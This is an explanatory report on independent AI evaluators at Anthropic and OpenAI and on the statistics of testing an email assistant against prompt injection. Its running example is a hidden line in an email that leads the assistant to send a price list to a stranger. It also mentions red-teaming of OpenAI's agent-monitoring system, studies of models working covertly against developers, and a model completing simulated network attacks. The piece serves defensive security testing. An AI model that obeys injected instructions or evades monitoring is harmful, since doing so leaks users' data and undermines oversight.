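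Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require METR to cut material in narrow categories but can't veto a finding, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a cut. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company also encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

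METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, and says they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses them. It has compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Banks can't choose their inspectors, so the comparison makes Anthropic's arrangement sound slightly more independent than it is. Even so, a 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators with desks at an AI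 company could become too deferential as well, as could someone who spends a year with the product team.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a good deal from employees, so it matters what employees are allowed to tell them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, though the company and the researchers disagree about why.

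OpenAI said on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The outlet also reported an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers replied on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

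Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said everyone still at OpenAI had learned from the dismissals that they could be fired too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it encouraged highly critical debate, and that it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

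The public evidence does not settle who is right. The three may have both raised unwelcome concerns and broken a rule, and OpenAI may sincerely believe that only the rule-breaking mattered. Other employees can't tell either, and those who don't know which conversations with METR would get them fired will be tempted to avoid talking to METR at all.

The researchers made a related point in an open letter. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the letter asked for well-defined procedures for working with outside experts without fear, and was addressed to the board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. These include the bodies that are supposed to hear objections when managers will not.

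Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI has not withdrawn altogether. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may see

OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour.

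Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

The terms vary, as the table shows for three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
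|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Talking to staff | Encouraged, as with colleagues | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told about others | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow cuts, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI may request cuts, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts; no results on unreleased models |

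The rule on conversations at OpenAI restricts what Apollo can publish from them. If an employee tells Apollo that a test was switched off before a launch, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and it probably also protects employees, who now know what they may say and to whom. But Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm things that OpenAI might prefer to keep quiet.

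Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it can't publish what it finds there, so the worst fault it discovers may never become public. The board's Safety and Security Committee will still get the full report, so somebody above the researchers' managers will know. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also promises to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and says its access is not "employee-like".

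Critics have compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

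Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it does not meet the promise. On the published terms, he is right. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The programme may still be a fair first step, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Some of the delay before publication has an ordinary security purpose. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Companies ask the same of people who report software faults, because attackers can use a weakness that is published before it is fixed.

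### The accord and the Illinois law

A company can change a promise it made alone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, puts similar promises into a shared document. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In the three lines model, the auditor and the committee should give overseers somebody to turn to when the builders' managers ignore them. The accord is voluntary, so a company that appoints a weak auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under it. OpenAI now cites the accord, rather than Altman's promise, as a commitment that its November programme supports.

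Illinois's audit law, SB 315, makes audits a legal duty, which a company can't drop when a launch is late or a negotiation goes badly. The audits may still be poor. An auditor who sees only what the company selects will miss much of what an employee could have pointed out, and one who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support evaluators, covering who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Its target date is 15 December 2026. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that payment deserves the most attention. The factories' auditors were independent firms working under a legal duty, yet they reported false readings until someone other than the factories chose and paid them.

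## Why the same input can give different outputs

An auditor who repeats Dana's test with the same email and another hundred runs could easily count no leaks, or four, even if neither of them made a mistake. The variation comes from the way a language model produces text, the computers that run it, and the mail, files and clock that the assistant consults.

### Picking the next token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Ordinary software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, give the standard formula. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability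 of the first would be

P₁ = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + exp(z₃/T))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. T is the temperature, a setting the developer can usually choose.

Suppose the assistant's model has just received the email with the hidden line. It gives a score of 4 to "Summary", which would begin a harmless reply, 2 to "Ask", which would begin a question to the employee, and 0 to "Open", which would begin a request to open the price list. At a temperature of 1, the words' weights are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(2) = 7.4 and exp(0) = 1. These add up to 63, so "Open" has a probability of 1/63, or 1.6 per cent, close to the rate Dana measured.

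| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summary" | 4 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| "Ask" | 2 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| "Open" | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 9.0% |

To pick a token, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.867 gives "Summary", one from there to 0.984 gives "Ask", and anything higher gives "Open". The numbers look random but come from a fixed procedure with a starting value called a seed, so a tester who controls the seed can generate the same numbers again.

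A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. In the example, this makes the assistant safer, but an attacker might find a wording that swaps the scores of "Summary" and "Open". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would then raise the chance of a leak from 86.7 to 98.2 per cent.

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software always takes the highest-scoring token instead. This removes the random draw, and many developers expect it to make the output repeatable. Not every supplier offers the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users of GPT-5 could not change the temperature.

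### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 1,000 and 4, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums, with more digits, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one scores higher.

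*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues against a common explanation for the changing order, which is that a graphics chip's many parallel processors finish in an unpredictable sequence. The company repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same numbers each time.

One explanation is that servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides each sum among the processors, and therefore the order of the additions. A user who sends the same text twice shares the server with different users each time, so the result depends on how busy the service is. The other users' text does not leak into the answer. In mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, the other requests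 in the batch can also affect which sub-networks a token uses, according to *DiFR* (2025).

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the variety must have come from differences that arose later in the answers.

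The company then replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for that model and set-up.

The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 with the first repeatable version. An improved routine cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than normal. On a shared server, the fix can also slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) argues that repeatability does not require making the sums independent of every possible batch, and proposes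 scheduling requests more carefully instead.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version of the fix for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, within two weeks. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM. It varied the batch, how the server split long prompts and how it reused earlier work, and checked whether the scores matched to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, also small, the best configuration matched in 447 and the worst in 209.

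Their test is strict, since slightly different scores often produce the same text. Even so, a team can't rely on a setting called "deterministic" without checking it on its own model. Qin and colleagues built a system that passed every comparison on seven models, but it runs on a single chip and is slower than the normal modes of both programs.

### How much outputs vary in practice

Most companies rent a model and have no control over the server's routines. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much results vary for such customers. They ran five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by as much as 15 per cent between the best and worst runs.

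The text varied much more than the answers. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for half the questions, but its text wasn't identical across all ten runs for any of them. Longer outputs varied more. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own chips without the usual server optimisations, the results were the same every time, which fits the later explanation about batches.

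All five models are old now, but newer ones also vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs 98.5 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5 per cent. Repeatability also depended on the prompt, so a team can't assume that a figure measured on one product applies to another.

Temperature zero can also make an agent worse at its job. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent of them at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 per cent at zero. Another, Devstral 2, did about equally well at a low temperature and at zero. Scores at temperature zero still varied between runs, by at least as much as at the higher temperatures, so a company that chose zero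 could make its agent less capable without making its results much more repeatable.

### Causes outside the model

An employee can type the same request on two mornings, and the model may still receive different text each time. Hydari and Iqbal list many ways this can happen, and most of them apply to the email assistant.

- The assistant searches the company's files before it answers. If somebody has added a document overnight, the search may return that one instead of yesterday's.
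- Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. A note that the employee "likes quick action" could make an outgoing message more likely.
- Tools return live data. The mailbox has new messages in it, and a calendar has lost a meeting.
- The software may put the date and time in the prompt, and "anything urgent" means something different an hour before a deadline.
- A slow mail server may cause a timeout, after which the software tries again or takes another route.
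- The supplier may replace the model or change the server without telling its customers.

A fixed seed does not control what the model receives during a run, such as the results of its tools. To repeat a run, a tester has to save everything the model received, including each tool's results, and play it back. Hydari and Iqbal say that a repeated run with a live database is not the same experiment. A security team that tests against a working mailbox should likewise treat each repeated run as a different experiment.

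### How small differences grow in agents

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and each action changes what an agent receives afterwards. Two runs that differ by a word can therefore end up far apart. Suppose that two runs have matched so far and have a probability p of matching at the next step as well. If p is the same at every step, the probability that they match for all n steps is

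P(same path) = pⁿ

An agent that repeats itself 99 per cent of the time at each step follows the same path through 50 steps in only about 60 per cent of cases (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 95 per cent per step, the figure drops to about 8 per cent.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which one small difference decided the outcome. A model at temperature zero had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

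Real agents don't have the same p at every step. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), repeated runs diverged by the second step in about half the tasks for a Llama model, but in only 4 to 6 per cent for Claude and GPT-5. Longer paths were associated with more distinct sequences of actions, as the formula would suggest. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

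Runs that take different paths can still reach the same result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, at a temperature of 1 and with simulated tools that always gave the same reply. Agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69. Even the hard tasks needed only about three tool calls on average, which makes it less surprising that 60 per cent of first divergences came in the first two steps.

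Yagubyan found that runs with different details were no more likely to fail, and calls this variation benign. That may be true of search terms, but in an attack on the email assistant, the recipient's address could be the only difference between a normal message and a leak. Yagubyan also found that details varied most when the request was vague, and "deal with anything urgent" is very vague.

### Variation, sensitivity and drift

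People often call any model behaviour that surprises them "non-deterministic". Three things can surprise Dana, and each needs a different response.

Variation between runs is what she found with her hundred copies of one email. Nothing she controls had changed, and 2 runs leaked.

A model is sensitive to wording if a small change in the input changes its behaviour. A model that always gives the same output for the same input can be just as sensitive as one whose outputs vary. If Dana replaces "send" with "forward" in the hidden line and the assistant leaks in 15 runs out of 100, it is sensitive to that word. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples substantially affected performance.

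Drift is change over weeks or months. Dana might send her original email again in June and find that 8 runs in 100 leak, because the supplier has updated the model or a colleague has rewritten its instructions. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an early example from Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. Staying on one version of the model, where the supplier allows it, prevents some drift but not the variation between runs.

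A tester who tries everything once can easily confuse the effects of wording, date and chance. If a prompt with the word "send" is safe and the same prompt with "forward" leaks data, each in a single run, the word may have mattered or the leak may have been chance. A single test at a later date leaves the same uncertainty. The tester needs to run each version repeatedly before attributing a difference to the wording or the date.

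### Race conditions and flaky tests

Security engineers have dealt with unpredictable software for decades, so varying outputs alone don't make AI security a new field. In a race condition, for example, the result depends on which of two operations happens first. If two people each try to withdraw £100 from an account that holds £100, and the bank's software checks the balance for both before it deducts anything, both get the money.

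Weaknesses that attackers can exploit on only some attempts are not new. An attacker can exploit a race that rarely succeeds by trying it many times. With Dirty COW, a flaw in the Linux operating system that became public in 2016, an ordinary user could run the same race repeatedly until it succeeded, and then take control of the machine.

Software testers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. John Micco of Google reported in 2016 that almost 16 per cent of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Yagubyan calls tests that check an agent's exact output "flaky by design", and recommends instead checking which tools the agent used.

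Engineers often rerun a flaky test and accept a pass. Doing this with Dana's email would be dangerous, because after a leak the next run has a 98 per cent chance of looking safe. A flaky test usually points to a fault in the test or its environment, but here Dana is looking for the occasional failure.

An engineer who finds a race can usually remove it with a lock, which makes the second operation wait for the first, but a lock can't remove the 1.6 per cent chance of "Open", because the software is designed to pick tokens by chance. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but the hidden line still affects the scores, and a slightly different line might give "Open" the highest score.

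A model that always gave the same output for the same input would still be hard to test completely. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, and a hidden instruction can be much longer than that. Testers will only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the model may fail every time on any of the others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre blames prompt injection on the missing boundary between instructions and data. That is a better candidate than varying outputs for what is new about AI security, because it would remain even if every output were repeatable.

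Varying outputs do add work, however, and not only in testing: a bug report that nobody can reproduce may still be correct.

### What repeatable inference would solve

Repeatable inference, meaning repeatable runs of a trained model, would help a security team most after an incident. Suppose an AI assistant has sent a price list to a stranger. With a full record of the text the model received, the tool results and the seed, the team could replay the run and then remove parts of the input until the leak stopped. Qin and colleagues point out that without repeatability, an operator may be unable to reproduce a request's result because it depended on the server's load at the time.

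Testing a change would also become easier, because a different output from the same recorded input would mean that somebody had changed the model, its instructions or the software. A customer could check that a supplier runs the model it advertises. According to *DiFR*, someone with the same model and set-up could repeat the calculation once and see whether the results match exactly. But the guarantee holds only while the set-up stays the same, and Qin and colleagues exclude different chips and software versions from theirs.

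Repeatable inference does not make the answers right. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that always returns zeros, which is perfectly deterministic but useless. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) makes the same point about agents, which can fail just as consistently as they succeed. An attacker who found an email that worked against an assistant with repeatable inference could expect it to keep working, as long as the rest of the input stayed the same.

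Some attacks on the server would also remain. To save time, servers store the work they have done on one user's text and reuse it for another's. Qin and colleagues mention an attack that reconstructed other people's prompts from the order in which such a server handled requests. Their system guarantees that reuse will not change anyone's output, but it does not hide that order.

A fixed seed can also mislead testers. If Dana keeps the temperature at 1 but uses the same seed for all hundred runs on a repeatable system, she gets the same output a hundred times. That output would most likely be safe, but employees whose runs start from other seeds would still face the 2 per cent risk.

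Even with the temperature at zero and a perfectly repeatable server, the same email can have different results in different mailboxes. In a company with 1,000 mailboxes, one per employee, it might leak a file from 20 and nothing from the rest. Dana would still have a failure rate to measure, but she would have to test many mailboxes instead of one mailbox many times.

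## Measuring security by repeated runs

A colleague who hears that the assistant leaks in 2 per cent of runs should ask how Dana set up those runs. She might have sent one email a hundred times or a hundred emails once each, and she might have used one mailbox or fifty. These choices can greatly change the result, so she needs to make them before she starts counting.

### What the rate counts

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. A tester has to specify four things to make this exact:

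- Which attacks. This covers the attacker's goal, such as getting hold of the price list, and the particular emails that pursue it. Emails from an old public collection will probably succeed less often than emails that somebody wrote for this assistant.
- How many attempts each attack gets, and whether one success among them is enough.
- Which settings. These include the version of the model, its instructions, the temperature, the assistant's permissions and the contents of the mailbox.
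- Which grader, and what rule it applies. If the assistant drafts a message with the price list attached but doesn't send it, two sensible people could disagree about whether that is a failure.

Suppose Dana sends 100 different emails ten times each, and 20 of the 1,000 runs leak, each from a different email. She can report that 2 per cent of runs leaked or that 20 per cent of emails caused a leak. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "attack success rate" can't tell which she chose.

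### Why published rates are hard to compare

Research papers often omit these details or differ on them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue that comparisons of attack success rates therefore often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them.

Their analogy is a medical trial. Nobody would compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one. But an AI study they examined did something similar. It reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack method and 31 per cent for a rival, against the same model. For the rival, the researchers generated one output per harmful request. For their own method they generated 392, had a scoring model pick the most promising, and graded that one. If a request succeeds in 1 per cent of single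 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 98%

The number of attempts could therefore explain much of the gap. To check, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two old Llama 2 models, with 49 outputs per request at each temperature setting. At almost every setting, about 20 per cent of single attempts succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature.

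They also took 160 requests from a study that had compared 17 attack methods, and sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests, compared with 88 per cent for the best of the 17 methods against the same model. The two studies used different graders, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but researchers who propose an elaborate attack should show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

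Some of the requests labelled harmful were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate, and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. A model that answers these barely harmful requests gets a bad safety score. Dana would make the same mistake if she counted every invoice to the outside accountant as a leak.

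The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. In one cited study, the success rate was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the grader followed fixed rules. When ChatGPT graded the outputs, it was 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Chouldechova and colleagues would accept a comparison of two rates only if the rates estimate things that make sense to compare and the tests really measure those things. This standard is demanding, but it applies only to rates. A red team that wants to know whether a leak is possible at all needs just one example. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that researchers can rarely correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail, so Dana has good reason to save every run.

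Security testers have similar problems in practice. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on a December 2024 workshop, concluded that evaluation methods had not kept up with AI systems. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, an interview study that CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes both testing and reporting as still inconsistent.

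### What a clean test rules out

Suppose Dana has settled her definition and runs the test 300 times without a leak. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. She can work out how large p would have to be for this chance to fall to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate had been higher than about 1 per cent, she would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak. For other numbers of clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a close approximation of the upper bound.

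Even with a bound of 1 per cent, an attacker may succeed by making many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The table applies this formula to the highest success rate consistent with a clean test.

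| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Even if Dana spent weeks on 3,000 runs and saw no leaks, a stranger who emailed every employee of a 1,000-person company might still have a better than even chance of getting the price list.

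If some runs do leak, she needs a range of plausible rates. The usual textbook formula, for a measured rate r in n runs, is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 2 leaks in 100 runs, the normal approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.7 to 4.7 per cent, although a leak rate can't be negative. For no leaks, it gives an interval of zero to zero, which implies that the assistant never leaks, but a clean test can't prove that.

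Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this formula while working at Anthropic, and using it was better than publishing no range. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated data to show that it is unreliable in small tests. Even with 100 results, ranges that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 per cent, or a Bayesian method, which starts from a stated assumption about the rate and updates it with the results.

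Dana's Wilson interval is about 0.6 to 7 per cent, so an auditor's count of four leaks would be consistent with hers. Security testers should probably be warier of the textbook formula than other evaluators, because it also goes wrong in large tests when failures are rare. With 1 leak in 1,000 runs, it gives a negative lower limit.

### Telling two versions apart

Comparing two versions of the assistant takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose the old version leaks 5 per cent of the time and the new one 2 per cent. Dana wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this the power of the test) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of runs she needs for each version is roughly

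n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. The formula gives 585 runs per version, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 590. If Dana stops at 100 runs per version, she has only about a one in five chance of detecting the improvement. To tell a rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent, she needs about 2,300 runs per version.

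She can save some runs by testing both versions on the same emails and comparing the results email by email. An email that fools one version is more likely to fool the other, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. In an example of Miller's, in which the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference at no cost. (The paper prints a reduction of a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

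Ten runs are far too few for most comparisons, as tests of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reported that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version (checkpoint) of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10.

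A success here means the model carried out an attack, whereas Dana counts attacks on a model, but the arithmetic is the same. AISI gives no intervals for these counts. The Wilson intervals are about 11 to 60 per cent for the earlier checkpoint and 31 to 83 per cent for the newer one, so they overlap widely.

Overlapping intervals do not quite settle whether the checkpoints differ, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, compares the two results directly. If both checkpoints had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 37 per cent of the time. A Bayesian comparison that starts by treating every rate as equally likely gives about a 90 per cent chance that the newer checkpoint is better. An improvement is probable, but ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish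 it, let alone that the rate has doubled. Establishing an improvement would take about 42 runs per checkpoint even if the true rates were exactly 30 and 60 per cent.

AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had not completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, this difference isn't conclusive by itself either. AISI also records how many steps each attempt completes. On The Last Ones, the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Step counts use more of the data than a tally of finishes, which matters when a single attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

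The rates also depend on AISI's settings. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI expects models to do better with more tokens, so even a precise rate would apply only to the token budget used in the test.

### Ten runs of one email and ten different emails

All these formulas assume that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not help to predict another. Whether this holds depends partly on what Dana wants to know. If she asks how often one particular email causes a leak, a hundred fresh sessions with that email are independent runs, provided the seeds differ and no run alters the mailbox for the next. The same runs are not independent if she asks how often hidden instructions in general cause a leak, because they all test one example.

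In practice she will probably test many emails several times each. Runs of the same email then tend to have similar results, because some emails are simply more effective than others. Statisticians describe this with a within-prompt correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the choice of email makes no difference and 1 if each email always leaks or never does. With m runs of each email and N runs in total, the test is worth about

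N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If Dana sends 100 emails ten times each and ρ is 0.5, her 1,000 runs are worth 1,000/5.5, or about 180. Running each email 100 times would bring the total to 10,000 runs, but they would be worth only about 198. Further repetition gives her a better estimate for each of her 100 emails and almost no new information about other emails.

A thousand different emails would be far better, if she could get them. Rewording one email a thousand times helps less, because the versions share an idea and tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found the same problem in ordinary tests of language models. On one reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was about three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping. Miller's correction works well in large tests, but in small ones Bowyer and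 colleagues got reliable intervals only from a Bayesian model that included the groups.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, because this changes the behaviour under test. Unless the company plans to run the assistant at that lower temperature, Dana would be testing it with different settings from the ones people will use.

### The average and the worst email

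An average leak rate can hide the fact that one email works every time, which is what an attacker wants to know. Suppose Dana tests two assistants with the same 100 emails. Assistant A leaks every time it receives one particular email and never with the other 99. Assistant B leaks 1 per cent of the time with each email. Both have an average leak rate of 1 per cent.

An attacker who finds the bad email can get the price list from assistant A whenever he likes. If he doesn't know which email it is, he can send all 100 and be certain to succeed. Against assistant B, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent, and choosing among these emails doesn't improve his chances.

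Counting an email as successful if it works at least once in 50 runs makes matters worse. Assistant A then scores 1 per cent, since only one email works, while assistant B scores about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Assistant A looks far safer, even though an informed attacker would prefer to face it. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their Llama experiment. Higher temperatures spread small chances of success over more requests, so the rate for "at least one in 49" rose although the average hardly changed.

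The two assistants are also the extreme cases of within-prompt correlation. For A the correlation is 1, so repeating an email adds no information. For B it is 0, so each repeat adds as much information as a new email would. Dana can't know in advance which assistant she has, so she needs to repeat at least some emails and report how the rates vary between emails as well as their average.

Some of the worst results will be luck, so she should be careful with them. If she gives each email ten runs against assistant B, about ten of the 100 emails will leak at least once, and each will appear to have a rate of 10 per cent or more. A fresh set of runs with only those emails will show which are really dangerous.

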